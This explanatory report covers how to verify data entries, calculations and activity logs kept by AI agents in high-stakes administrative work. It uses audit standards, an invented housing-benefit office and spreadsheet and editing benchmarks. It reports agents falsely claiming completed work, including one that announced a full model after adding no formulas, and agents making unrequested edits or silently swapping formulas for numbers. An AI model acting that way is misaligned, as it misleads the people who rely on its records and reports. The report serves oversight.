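# Verifying records kept by AI agents in high-stakes administrative processes

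## Agent-kept records and what it means to verify them

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, for example to open a file, look up a rule, write a row to a database or draft a letter. The harness is the software that runs the model and executes its tool calls. It usually also writes the activity log, a stored, step-by-step account of what the agent did. An agent-kept record is any data entry, log entry or calculated figure that an agent created or last changed.

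Verifying an agent-kept record means checking against evidence whether it is true, whether any record that should accompany it is missing, and whether its arithmetic is right. People have long checked one another's records this way, and most of the vocabulary comes from auditing. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that the auditor's tests stay the same when agents keep the records, but the sources of evidence change, because an agent's actions may leave no trace outside its own log and the agent often records its own approvals.

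### Where a wrong entry does harm

An administrative process is high-stakes here if a wrong entry can make someone lose money, medical care or legal standing before anyone notices the error. Benefits, payroll, tax, medical files and company accounts all qualify. In each, other people act on the record and rarely check the source documents. For example, a payment run uses the stored income, and the next doctor reads the stored list of medicines.

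The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which pays disability benefits, already uses AI in this kind of work. According to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026), the VA's Automated Decision Support system helped cut the average time to process a claim from 141 days to 81. The department reported 94% accuracy for single issues within claims and 83% for whole claims. One wrong issue makes the whole claim wrong, which could account for the gap. If errors were independent, a claim with three issues would be entirely right 83% of the time (0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94). Both figures cover staff and software together, so neither is an error rate for the AI. In July 2026, VA officials said that AI would not replace human claims processors, while Nikki Budzinski, a member of Congress, said that some VA employees had reported incorrect information from the claims technology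 (Robles, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, 2026). Her account is second-hand and doesn't include a count, but it concerns the kind of error at issue here.

Company accounts offer better data. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*, describes a study by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, who surveyed 277 accountants and analysed task-level data from 79 small and mid-sized firms. AI tools had taken over repetitive jobs such as sorting transactions into categories. Accountants who used them finished monthly statements 7.5 days sooner, and the firms' records became 12% more granular, with "payroll", for example, split into bonuses, benefits and meals. More granular records are not necessarily more accurate, because finer categories also give the software more ways to misfile an amount, and 62% of the surveyed accountants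 said they worried about AI-generated errors. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* discloses that the researchers worked with a company that makes such software.

Neither case shows an agent updating official files on its own, but officials are preparing for that step. In a June 2026 talk, Brian Peltier, chief AI officer of the US Social Security Administration, called agentic AI ready for mission use. He also warned that it is "nondeterministic", meaning it can do things its users do not expect, so agencies must keep testing it and sampling its work in production. MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief* reports a more modest example of success from the talk, a chatbot that finds policy documents for staff. Staffing is another pressure toward less human review. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the AI loop "untenable" because of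 cuts, according to Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*. An office in that position cannot assume that a person has looked at each record.

### One record, from payslip to monthly total

An invented housing-benefit office will supply the worked numbers from here on. Its agent updates 20,000 case records a month. The office pays each tenant the rent minus 30% of whatever monthly income exceeds £400:

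payment = rent − 0.30 × (monthly income − £400)

A tenant with £400 or less receives the full rent. The average payment is £600, so the office pays out £12 million a month. Assume that 1% of the records, or 200, are wrong. The 1% figure keeps the arithmetic easy and is not an estimate for any real model.

For example, a tenant with a rent of £900 and an income of £1,400 uploads a payslip. This is the source document, the evidence the record should rest on. The agent reads the image and picks out £1,400 as her monthly income (extraction), which takes judgement because a payslip may show gross pay, net pay, overtime and a running total for the year. The agent then writes 1,400 into the income field of her case record (entry). It calculates that her income is £1,000 over the threshold, takes 30% of that, which is £300, and subtracts it from the £900 rent, leaving a payment of £600 (calculation).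 Finally, the agent adds a short note to her file, and her payment goes into the monthly summary that a manager reads. The harness logs the tool calls throughout.

A checker therefore looks at the data, the calculations and the activity log. The data are the stored facts, such as rent and income, and they should match both the source document and the tenant's real situation. The calculations are right if the payment follows from the stored facts under the rule. The activity log should show every step the agent took and no others.

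Any one of these can be wrong while the other two are right. Suppose the agent swaps two digits and stores an income of £1,040 instead of £1,400. The calculation is correct for that income, but the payment comes out at £900 − 0.30 × £640 = £708, which is £108 too much. The log is also accurate, because the agent did open the payslip and did write 1,040. Or suppose the income is right but the agent forgets the £400 threshold and takes 30% of the whole £1,400. The tenant then gets £480, which is £120 too little. Finally, suppose the payment is the correct £600, but the log records a check against the tenancy agreement that the agent never made. An officer who relies on the log will believe there is evidence for the rent when there is none.

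The swapped digits create a silent error, a wrong entry that triggers no warning and looks correct. An income of £1,040 is as ordinary as one of £1,400. The monthly total would not reveal the error either. If all 200 wrong records carried the same £108 overpayment, the office would lose £21,600 a month, which is 0.18% of the £12 million.

### The properties auditors test

Auditors break the question of whether a record is right into parts they can test separately. The international standard ISA 315 calls these parts assertions, meaning claims that an organisation's managers make, openly or by implication, when they present their accounts as correct. Singapore's institute of chartered accountants (ISCA) issued the standard there as *SSA 315 (Revised 2021)* (2021). Three of the assertions about transactions matter most for agent-kept records.

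Occurrence means that the recorded events happened and concern this organisation. Completeness means that the records include every event they should. Accuracy means that the amounts and other details are right. The list also includes cut-off (the event is in the correct period) and classification (it is in the correct account). In a benefits office, an agent would make a cut-off error if it entered a March pay rise as April's, and a classification error if it stored a maintenance payment as wages.

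In ISCA's text, authorization is a control, something an organisation does to keep its records right, so it does not belong to that list, although people often mention them together. An authorization affirms that a transaction is valid. A more senior person typically gives it, but software can too, for instance by approving any invoice whose price falls within a set tolerance of the purchase order. The distinction is narrower for public bodies, whose managers, ISCA notes, often also assert that transactions complied with law, regulation or other authority. A housing-benefit office makes that assertion with every payment, so authorization can be treated as a fourth property here.

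In practice, checks for these properties differ in where the checker starts. ACCA's *The audit of assertions*, a guide for accountancy students, uses sales as an example. To test occurrence, the auditor picks entries from the ledger and traces them back to invoices, dispatch notes and customer orders. To test completeness, the auditor traces customer orders forward to the ledger, because a missing entry cannot turn up in a sample of entries. To test accuracy, the auditor redoes the calculations.

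| Property | Question at the invented office | Path of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Did this recorded change of income really happen? | From the case record back to the payslip |
| Completeness | Did every change that tenants reported reach a record? | From the incoming payslips forward to the case records |
| Accuracy | Are the income, the rent and the payment right? | Compare the stored facts with the documents, then recompute the payment |
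| Authorization | Did someone with the power to approve this do so? | From the payment to an approval that the agent did not write |

Suppose the tenant's pay goes up to £1,900 and she sends a new payslip, which the agent never opens. Her payment should fall to £450 but stays at £600. A checker who starts from her case record finds an income of £1,400 and a payslip that shows the same amount. The recorded event occurred, the figure matches its document, and the payment follows from the figure. Only a checker who starts from the inbox will find the unopened payslip and the £150 overpayment.

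Authorization can also fail on its own. Suppose the agent raises a tenant's recorded rent from £900 to £950 based on a genuine letter from the landlord, but the office's policy allows only an officer to change rents. The new payment of £650 is correct, but the agent had no authority to make the change. Good results on one property do not make up for missing evidence on another. *Audit Evidence*, guidance from the Kenyan accountants' institute ICPAK, makes this point about stock in a warehouse, where proof that the goods exist does not help determine what they are worth.

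### The assurance engagement

When such a check has to convince outsiders, its formal version is an assurance engagement, a term from another international standard, available as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022). A practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion, which is meant to raise other people's confidence in information that somebody has measured against criteria. At the housing office, that information might be the statement that last month's payments followed the rule. The office is responsible for the payments, the practitioner examines them, and the council that funds the scheme reads the conclusion.

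The standard covers assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information, which have their own standards. It could cover a claim about an activity log, such as the claim that the log contains every change the agent made to a case file.

Before accepting the work, the practitioner must confirm that several preconditions are met, two of which are directly relevant to agents. The first is that the criteria are suitable. If the office has no written rule on whether overtime counts as income, two checkers can read the same payslip and disagree about whether the agent made a mistake. The second is that the practitioner expects to be able to obtain the evidence. If the office deletes payslip images once the agent has extracted the figures, nobody can check those figures from the office's own files, however detailed its logs are.

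Practitioners offer either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, they reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then give an opinion. For limited assurance, they do less work, accept more risk, and report only whether they noticed anything that makes them believe the information is materially misstated. Misstatements include omissions and innocent mistakes. Neither level provides certainty. Everyday checking inside an office meets few of the formal requirements, but it can follow the same order by fixing the criteria first, then making sure the evidence exists, and only then looking at the records.

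### Evidence from another hand

The case record, the log entry, the payment calculation and the note on the file all agree on the £1,040 figure. Their agreement doesn't help a reviewer confirm that the figure is right, because all four come from the same reading of one payslip. The reviewer could check the figure in seconds by looking at the payslip itself.

This is why it matters who writes a record. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish version of the audit evidence standard, defines audit evidence as including both the information in the accounting records and information from other sources. ICPAK considers external evidence more reliable than internal evidence, and internal information more reliable when the organisation's controls over it work. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner who finds that two sources conflict has to work out what further checks would resolve the conflict. Someone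 who reads only what the agent wrote effectively has one source, and so may never find a conflict.

Accountants have long used segregation of duties, which ISCA describes as having different people authorize transactions, record them and hold the assets, so that nobody can both commit and conceal an error or fraud. An agent that reads the payslip, enters the income, works out the payment and writes up the case does most of those jobs itself. Even if it has no intent to deceive, a misreading that causes an error also affects every record a reviewer would use to find that error.

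The case for a second writer is even stronger when the problem is omission. In a teaching example that Zhao constructs, an agent's signed log passes every technical check and lists three outgoing emails, but the mail gateway, which another team runs, shows four from the same account. Nothing in the log indicates that a fourth exists. Zhao bases a set of rules for testing claims about agents on cases like this, but the housing office needs only the point that an unaltered log can be incomplete.

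Sometimes no outside record exists. ISCA gives the example of a telephone company, whose calls leave nothing for an auditor to observe, so auditors mostly test the controls that capture the calls and pass them to billing. The housing office, by contrast, has payslips, tenancy agreements and bank statements, which all come from people outside the office rather than from the agent.

The employer wrote the payslip, but the tenant handed it in and could have altered it, since a lower income gets her a higher payment. An income record straight from the tax authority would not pass through her hands, though it might be some months out of date. Independence is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the error being checked for. The payslip is an excellent check on whether the agent misread the income, but a weaker check on whether the tenant changed the figure.

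## How agent-kept records differ from spreadsheets

Without an agent, an office would often keep records like the tenant's in a spreadsheet, where each cell holds either a typed value or a formula that computes a value from other cells. An agent can also work inside a spreadsheet, and what it leaves there varies a lot.

### One payment, stored two ways

Suppose the invented housing office keeps the tenant in row 2 of a sheet, with her £900 rent in cell B2 and her £1,400 income in C2. The £400 threshold is in G1 and the 30% rate is in G2. The payment cell, D2, could hold this formula:

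=B2-G2*MAX(0,C2-G1)

MAX prevents a negative deduction for a tenant who earns less than £400. The cell displays 600. If an agent instead worked out the payment itself and wrote 600 into D2, the sheet would look identical on screen.

The formula and the stored number diverge when an input changes. If an officer updates the income to £1,900, the formula gives £450, but the stored number stays at £600 and the office overpays by £150 a month until someone notices.

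A wrong payment is also easier to detect and explain when the cell holds a formula. Suppose D2 displays 480 because the calculation leaves out the threshold. A checker can click on the cell, read =B2-G2*C2 and see the mistake. If the cell holds only a number, the checker has to work out the right payment separately to discover that £480 is wrong, and then guess at the cause.

Formulas save even more effort across 20,000 tenants. The office copies one formula down the column, so a checker can read it once and use software to confirm that the other 19,999 cells follow the same pattern. With stored numbers, the checker has to check each payment separately, because the agent may have got one right and the next one wrong. But a formula doesn't protect against a wrong input, such as the £1,040 with the swapped digits.

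A wrong formula also causes errors in every row. If the formula left out the threshold, every tenant who earns more than £400 would lose £120 a month. If all 20,000 tenants earned more than that, the monthly total would fall from £12 million to £9.6 million, which a manager would probably notice. If an agent made the same mistake in 50 separate calculations, the total would fall by only £6,000.

### What agents leave in workbooks

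*Finch* (Dong, Zhang et al., 2026) tested AI systems on 172 finance and accounting jobs, drawing heavily on the files and emails of the energy company Enron. Most jobs combined several tasks, such as entering data, finding figures in other files and calculating. GPT 5.1 Pro, one of the strongest systems of late 2025, passed 38.4% of the jobs when people graded its work. In the 2025 preprint, the system's pass rate fell from 44.3% on jobs with one or two tasks to 23.5% on jobs with more tasks. A single critical error, omission or unintended change was enough to fail a job, so these pass rates give little indication of how many individual cells were wrong.

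The graders also ran into the problem with D2. Some systems had silently replaced formulas with fixed values, and people who inspected the workbooks on screen sometimes missed the change. An AI grader that received a list of the changed cells caught some of these cases.

Newer agents also type in numbers where a professional would use formulas. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl et al., 2026) tested more than 18 agents on building financial workbooks, using tasks from modelling competitions and a training course. The versions of Claude and ChatGPT that run inside Excel often typed in numbers this way, though the numbers were usually correct. In a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows, the web version of Claude computed correct results outside Excel and pasted them in, and the study's AI grader failed the work as "unauditable".

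An agent can produce correct numbers without formulas because it often runs a script (a short program) in a temporary workspace and copies only the results into the workbook. A checker can read the script and run it again if the harness saves it, but has only the number if the harness deletes it. Even when the script exists, the checker may not be able to see it. Dong and colleagues found that ChatGPT's tools often hid its code, so they had to infer the causes of its errors from its behaviour and written reasoning.

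The housing payment could therefore end up in the records in at least four forms:

| What the agent leaves | Can a checker read the rule? | Payment if income becomes £1,900 | Payment if the threshold becomes £450 (income still £1,400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula that points to the threshold and rate cells | Yes | £450 | £615 |
| A formula with 400 and 0.3 typed into it | Yes | £450 | Stays at £600 |
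| A number and the saved script | Yes, in the script | £600 until someone reruns the script | £600 until someone updates and reruns the script |
| A number alone | No | Stays at £600 | Stays at £600 |

People also leave bare numbers in spreadsheets. Sometimes a user types a number over a formula, which Raymond Panko, a University of Hawaii researcher on spreadsheet errors, calls "hardwiring". His paper *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000) cites a 1995 survey of an Australian mining company that found hardwiring in about 30% of its spreadsheets. Locking the formula cells prevents this, and an office could lock them against changes by an agent too.

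### Getting the same answer twice

A spreadsheet formula gives the same result from the same inputs every time, unless it uses random numbers or the current date. An agent given the same inputs may produce different results. In *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements*, Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili (2026) tested Excel AI, a ChatGPT add-on, using the older GPT-4o model. It built correct, reusable spreadsheets for seven of eight short word problems. For the eighth, it filled a column with correct numbers instead of formulas, and it produced different spreadsheets when they ran the problem again.

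The researchers also tried the Wall Task, a one-paragraph exercise in pricing a wall for a client. Excel AI correctly calculated a bid of $1,684.80 for a lava-rock wall but left out the formulas the instructions had asked for. When the researchers accepted its offer of a "dynamic" version, they received an almost perfect workbook with every input in its own cell. When they started over without the instructions and accepted the same offer, the file opened with an error message, and some formulas were wrong or missing. A handful of runs on an old model can't provide an error rate, but they show how much the form of the output can vary for the same task.

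Repeatability matters most in a dispute. Suppose the tenant appeals in September against her March payment. If the office has kept the March workbook, an officer can open it and see how £600 follows from the rent and the income. If the agent redid the case, it would be making a new calculation, possibly with a different model. Grossman and colleagues saw their tool's output change over a three-month project, presumably because the vendor was updating it. So the office has to store the inputs and method the agent used in March.

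None of this makes a repeatable answer a correct one. A formula that leaves out the threshold will give £480 every time.

### Tracing a figure to its inputs

Spreadsheet software can highlight the cells that feed a formula, so a checker can trace a total back to the typed inputs and find errors that the total doesn't reveal. In one task, Yen and colleagues asked Claude to add up the previous four quarters at each point in time. Its formula's range was off by one quarter, but the quarterly figures were so similar that the answer still came out as expected. Comparing answers would not have revealed the mistake, but the AI grader found it because it could read the formula.

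With an agent, a figure can often be traced back only as far as the model. The tenant's payment depends on the £1,400, which depends on some part of a payslip image, but no cell reference shows which part. The office may not even know what the model received. The test software built for *Finch* cut content from the end of any spreadsheet too large for the model and added a notice telling the model about the cut. If a commercial tool did this with the housing office's 20,000 rows, the agent could report a monthly total that left out the last tenants. The vendor's documentation might not mention the cut, since *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that makers of commercial tools usually don't publish how they pass spreadsheet data to models.

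Real spreadsheets can be hard to trace too. The typical *Finch* job involved about 15,000 cells, and the largest had 3.7 million. In one Enron pricing sheet, a column heading suggested a daily measure of exposure, but the formula underneath included a 55-day payment delay. An employee who read only the heading would have misunderstood every figure in that column. Agents make tracing harder when they put a whole calculation into one very long formula, as Claude often did in the *MBABench* tests. A busy manager can inspect such a formula but may not be able to follow it.

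### How far an edit reaches

When an officer types a new income into a spreadsheet, that cell changes, along with the results of any formulas that depend on it. An agent that receives a whole file and returns a new one could change anything in it. In one *MBABench* task, the web version of Claude only had to fill in blanks in an accounts template, but it rebuilt the entire template. In another, ChatGPT Pro replaced a supplied sheet of assumptions with its own version.

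The AI grader in *Finch* scored this tendency separately and judged that Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided unnecessary changes in 55.8% of the jobs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 64.0%. Dong and colleagues warn that the grader gave all four of its scores in one step and may have mixed them up, so these percentages are rough.

When an agent rewrites a whole file, the checker has much more to review. If the agent returns a new copy of the housing office's file after updating one income, someone has to confirm that the other 19,999 rows are unchanged. Software can make that comparison quickly, but only if the office kept the old file.

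The harness can avoid the problem by giving the agent a tool that changes one field of one database record, so that its edits can be as local as any in a spreadsheet. The harness that Yen and colleagues built for their tests made the agent enter formulas one cell at a time. This was slow, and Claude Opus 4.6 needed 3,138 calls for one workbook, but a log could capture each change as a separate step.

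### Who writes the history and the explanation

Many shared spreadsheet programs record who changed a cell and when, without relying on the person who made the change. Saved versions of a file can serve the same purpose. Dong and colleagues reconstructed some of the *Finch* jobs by comparing successive versions of old workbooks, without asking the employees who had edited them. An office that keeps every version of a file gets the same kind of evidence about an agent's edits.

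The reasons for a change usually come from whoever made it, and an agent's explanation can be fluent but false. On a hard *MBABench* task, whose reference solution contains 20,925 formulas, Grok 4.20 made eight tool calls and added no formulas. It then reported "a complete dynamic 30-year integrated model" and gave made-up answers. Anyone could have refuted the claim by counting the formulas in the workbook. A case file containing only numbers and notes would not allow such a quick test.

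People's accounts of their own work, like agents' accounts, are not very reliable. In a 1999 experiment described in Panko's 2000 paper, students who had just built a spreadsheet estimated the chance that they had made an error. The median estimate was 10%, but 86% had made one. People rarely invent work they haven't done, though, and a manager can later ask them how they reached a figure. An agent asked the same question may produce a new explanation that has little to do with how it reached the figure.

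### How often spreadsheets are wrong

Replacing an agent with a spreadsheet would not give the housing office accurate records. Researchers measure accuracy with the cell error rate, the share of cells that contain an original mistake rather than one inherited from another cell. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) puts the expected rate at 1% to 5%. The average rate was 3.9% in 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people, working alone, built spreadsheets for set tasks.

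Small rates add up when one result depends on many cells. If each of n cells has an independent chance e of being wrong, and any mistake spoils the result, the chance of a wrong result is:

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With a cell error rate of 3.9%, a result that depends on 25 cells is wrong about 63% of the time, and a result that depends on 100 cells is wrong about 98% of the time. Even with an error rate of 1%, a result that depends on 100 cells is wrong about 63% of the time.

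Audits of spreadsheets in actual use also find errors, although the share with errors depends heavily on the audit method. Panko's 2000 paper combined seven audits from 1987 to 2000, which found errors in 24% of 367 spreadsheets. But 273 of those spreadsheets came from a 1992 tax audit that counted only errors large enough to require extra tax. Of the 54 spreadsheets audited from 1997 onwards, generally with better methods, 91% had errors. By 2016, Panko had results from 85 intensive inspections, most of which took several days per spreadsheet, and 94% of the spreadsheets had errors. Those 85 include the 54 from the earlier paper, so the two results are not independent. The inspections are also more than twenty years old, and commercial auditors did most of them, probably on larger and more important spreadsheets than average.

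*Kale* (2026), which introduces a new spreadsheet system, reports that Google Sheets users made errors at rates of 30% to 83% in four of the five risky situations tested. The tests covered situations that the new system was meant to fix, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. A common source of error is a total that covers a fixed range of rows. If the housing office's total stops at the 20,000th tenant, it will leave out the next tenant added.

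The Wall Task allows a rough comparison between people and AI. In Panko's figures, 35% of 102 undergraduates made at least one error in their spreadsheets for the task, while Excel AI got all the numbers right on its first attempt. But the task has been in print since 1999, so the model's training data may have included it.

The housing office can check a benefit payment by recalculating it separately from the written rule, whether a person or an agent produced the first figure. By contrast, Panko (2006) points out in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* that testers of a complex spreadsheet usually have no known correct answer to compare its results with.

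### Where agents can keep better records

Software can make an agent follow rules that people often ignore. Yen and colleagues built a harness that checked every formula and recalculated the workbook after each change. Across more than 1,850 attempts, no finished file contained a visible formula error such as a division by zero. Silent errors still got through, however. On the easiest task, all four working agents overlooked the same item and reported year-two cash of $1,275 instead of $1,375.

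A larger advantage is that an agent can cite a source for every entry. In a spreadsheet, a typed income of 1,400 has no link to the payslip it came from, and a clerk who enters thousands of figures a month is unlikely to add one. An agent could store the payslip's file name, the page and the exact words next to the number, such as "Gross pay 1,400.00". Some products already do part of this. For example, Claude for Excel can cite specific cells when it explains a formula, but a cell citation doesn't show where a typed input came from.

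With a citation to the payslip, an officer could check the income in seconds. A separate text-recognition program could also search the payslip for the stored figure. If the agent had swapped the digits and stored £1,040, the search would probably find no match. But if the agent had copied the year-to-date total by mistake, the search would find a match, because that number is also on the payslip. Someone still has to judge whether the agent cited the right line.

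Citations can also help find missing entries. If the office compares its own list of incoming payslips with the citations in the case records, any payslip that no record cites needs a closer look. This comparison would flag the tenant's unopened £1,900 payslip.

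## How errors enter the records

An agent at the fictional housing office can introduce errors by misreading a payslip, filing an amount under the wrong heading, or damaging one record while updating another. It can also rely on an old note, invent an entry to make two totals agree, or take an action that can't be undone. These errors leave different traces. For example, an amount misread from a payslip conflicts with the payslip on file, but an invented entry has no source document to check it against.

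### Misread documents and wrong categories

Many accountants want AI to turn pages of bank statements into a table. In 2025, models given this task dropped rows, swapped digits and lost minus signs, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), which gives no counts. Suppose a tenant's statement shows £1,600 in wages and a £200 repayment to her employer, so her income is £1,400. If the agent drops the minus sign on the repayment, her recorded income becomes £1,800 and her payment falls from £600 to £480.

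An agent can also copy an amount correctly but put it in the wrong category. The right category often depends on facts outside the transaction. A company's payment to Uber, for instance, may belong under different headings depending on which account it came from. Suppose the invented office's rule excludes travel refunds from income, and the agent counts a £120 refund as wages. The recorded income becomes £1,520 and the tenant gets £564, which is £36 too little, yet every amount still matches the bank statement.

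Most figures on how often models choose the wrong category come from companies that sell accounting software, so the true rate is hard to establish. One such company, Digits, tested 19 general-purpose models in 2025 on 17,792 transactions from more than 100 small businesses. Public Accountant reports that none got more than 70% right and that Digits' own product did better. Digits' later *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* used 2,000 transactions from four businesses and an answer key from an independent panel of accountants, and reports that general models did better than outsourced human accountants. The two samples differ, so the results don't measure progress exactly, but they suggest that the 2025 figure is out of date.

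DualEntry, another vendor, tested 19 models on 101 accounting tasks in 2026. GPT-5.4 came first, with a score that Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* gives as 77.3%. DualEntry's *AI Accounting Benchmark* put Claude Opus 4.6 near the bottom of the same round with 38.6%, but the model scored 80.2% in a later round, described in DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026). A released model is unlikely to double its score by itself, so DualEntry probably changed the questions, the scoring or the way it ran the model, and neither percentage is usable as an error rate.

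The pattern across tasks is more believable. ERP News reports accuracy above 90% for classifying transactions and writing journal entries, and a sharp drop for the month-end close, where an accountant has to bring many entries together. But DualEntry lists only 12 or 13 questions in each category, so each question is worth about eight percentage points. Newer models also struggled with harder accounting work in July 2026, when *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 160 tasks such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions. The best, Claude Fable 5, averaged 56.4% on grading criteria written by accountants.

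### Changes nobody asked for

Agents sometimes introduce errors into records they had no reason to touch. Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, measured this with OfficeEditBench, a set of 170 editing tasks on spreadsheets, presentations and text documents. Each task specifies what must change and what must stay the same, and an output passes only if it meets every requirement. They collected results from three products up to 26 September 2026. Codex, running a model labelled gpt-6-sol, passed 42 of the 50 easy tasks and 44 of the 70 medium ones. WorkBuddy passed 43 and 37, and Doubao 29 and 35. None of the products passed any of the 50 hard tasks, which spread one change across three linked files.

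Unrequested changes alone can't explain those zeros, because no output on the hard tasks made all the required changes either. The easy tasks separate the two problems better. Codex made the requested change in all 50, but in eight spreadsheets a hidden sheet called "Lists" had become visible. That may be harmless, but in a housing office a hidden sheet might hold bank details.

Other failures would mislead the next person to use the file. According to its operator, WorkBuddy replaced an averaging formula with a fixed number, like the £600 stored in the housing office's payment cell. In another task, WorkBuddy correctly changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance but dropped the condition that the supplier must first send a valid invoice, so someone who checked only the deadline would have missed the error.

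OfficeEditBench's software may reject some acceptable work because some of its checks require exact wording. No human reviewers independently judged the outputs, and the products had different opportunities to retry. The pass rates are therefore a poor basis for choosing between products, but the individual failures are real changes that a checker would want to know about.

Instructions can reduce unnecessary edits but may not eliminate them. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) measured how far models went beyond the necessary fix when they repaired computer code. An explicit instruction reduced GPT-5.5's excess changes from 0.30 to 0.16 on the study's scale and Claude Opus 4.7's from 0.07 to 0.06. *DocOps* (2026), a test of agents on document work, found edits that were correct where they were made but damaged formulas or validation rules elsewhere in the file. A validation rule stops a cell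 from accepting impossible values, so breaking one makes later errors easier to enter.

### Twenty edits to one document

Measuring how much damage builds up over many edits requires knowing what the document should look like at the end. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) pairs each edit with a second one that reverses it, so the correct result is the original document. In one case, a model splits the accounting ledger of a non-profit called Hack Club into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges those files back into one ledger in date order. Software can then compare this ledger with the original, without a human answer key.

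The DELEGATE-52 benchmark contains 310 sets of documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. The documents are short, at 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one), but each comes with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that the task doesn't need. Nineteen models each made ten round trips (20 interactions) per set. A separate program for each domain compared the meaning of the content. In a recipe, for example, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, while changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

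After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT 5.4 71.5%. These three strongest models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Results varied widely by domain. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models finished with essentially no loss. Laban and colleagues required a score of 98% to call a model "ready" for a domain, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models did worse on tasks that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging, than on local changes.

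About 80% of the total loss came from round trips in which the score fell by at least ten points, while other round trips left the document almost perfect. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT 5.4's had had at least one such drop. So an office that watched a few good edits could easily conclude that the agent was safe.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the strongest ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. This affects which simple checks are useful. If the housing office counts its rows before and after an edit, it will notice that 300 tenants have disappeared, but it won't notice that the agent has swapped two tenants' rents, because the count will still be 20,000.

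Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models a harness that could read files, write files and run code, and all four did worse than when they wrote out the new document directly. They lost about six more points on average, though GPT 5.4 lost only three more, ending at 68.3%. With tools, the models had to process two to five times as much input, and they often rewrote whole files instead of editing them with code. GPT 5.4 used code alone for 45% of its edits, compared with 10% for GPT 4.1. The tasks left out jobs that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet, where tools would help most.

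That harness was deliberately basic. In May 2026, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* described the benchmark as a stress test and warned against treating its harness as typical of commercial systems, which can add checks between steps. The files were also plain text, and in the main test the models wrote out whole files. An agent limited to changing single database fields cannot do that.

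The models are also no longer the latest. GPT 4o scored 14.7% and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%, so current models would probably lose less. The OfficeEditBench results from September 2026 suggest that unwanted changes remain a problem in newer products, but they don't include a comparable rate of loss.

### Whether errors compound

Laban and colleagues write that errors compound over long interactions. We can test a simple version of that claim with their scores. If every round trip preserved the same share s of the remaining content, the score after n round trips would be sⁿ. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8% after its first round trip. At a constant rate it would have scored 0.968¹⁰, or about 72%, after ten, but it scored 80.9%.

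| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20, at a constant rate | After 20, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 55.6% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55.0% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41.1% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39.4% | 64.1% |

The other 14 models also finished above the constant-rate figure, so damage accumulated more slowly as the runs went on. A short trial may not reveal differences between models that appear later. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 started almost level but finished 16 points apart.

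Averaging explains some of the slowdown. Suppose half the documents lose nothing and the rest lose 6.4% of their remaining content on each round trip. The average after one round trip is 96.8%, the same as Gemini's. After ten it is 75.8%, because half the documents are still intact. Repetition may explain more of the slowdown. Most sets had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so later rounds reused earlier ones, and a model that had managed an edit once may have been likely to do so again. Gemini's scores fit this explanation. They stayed close to what a constant rate of loss would predict for the first 12 interactions (83.9% observed, 82.3% predicted), then fell only three more points.

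The decline slowed but did not stop. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT 5.4's score fell to 58.7%. Document length also had a larger effect as edits accumulated. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 points after 20.

In bookkeeping, a model's errors can grow faster than its first month of work would predict. Penrose Labs, a New York research team, built AccountingBench from a year of financial data from a real software company and asked models to close its books month by month. In the 2025 results, as quoted by Public Accountant, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month, but later they were more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars. An error compounding at 1% a month would reach only 12.7% after 12 months.

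One company's balances are weak evidence, and errors that cancel out don't show up in a balance. Still, a plausible reason for the difference is that each month's accounts start from the previous month's closing figures, so uncorrected errors can carry forward. Penrose found that models sometimes recorded transactions before they had worked out what the source data meant, had trouble correcting them afterwards and eventually stopped trying.

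Errors therefore build up at the housing office if the agent bases each new record on the old one. Assume again that 1% of monthly updates are wrong. If the agent reads every tenant's income from a new payslip, about 200 of the 20,000 records will be wrong in any month. If it adjusts the old record instead, earlier errors remain, and after 12 months about 11% of the records (1 − 0.99¹²), or 2,270, will contain at least one error, assuming that errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

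### Old notes reused as facts

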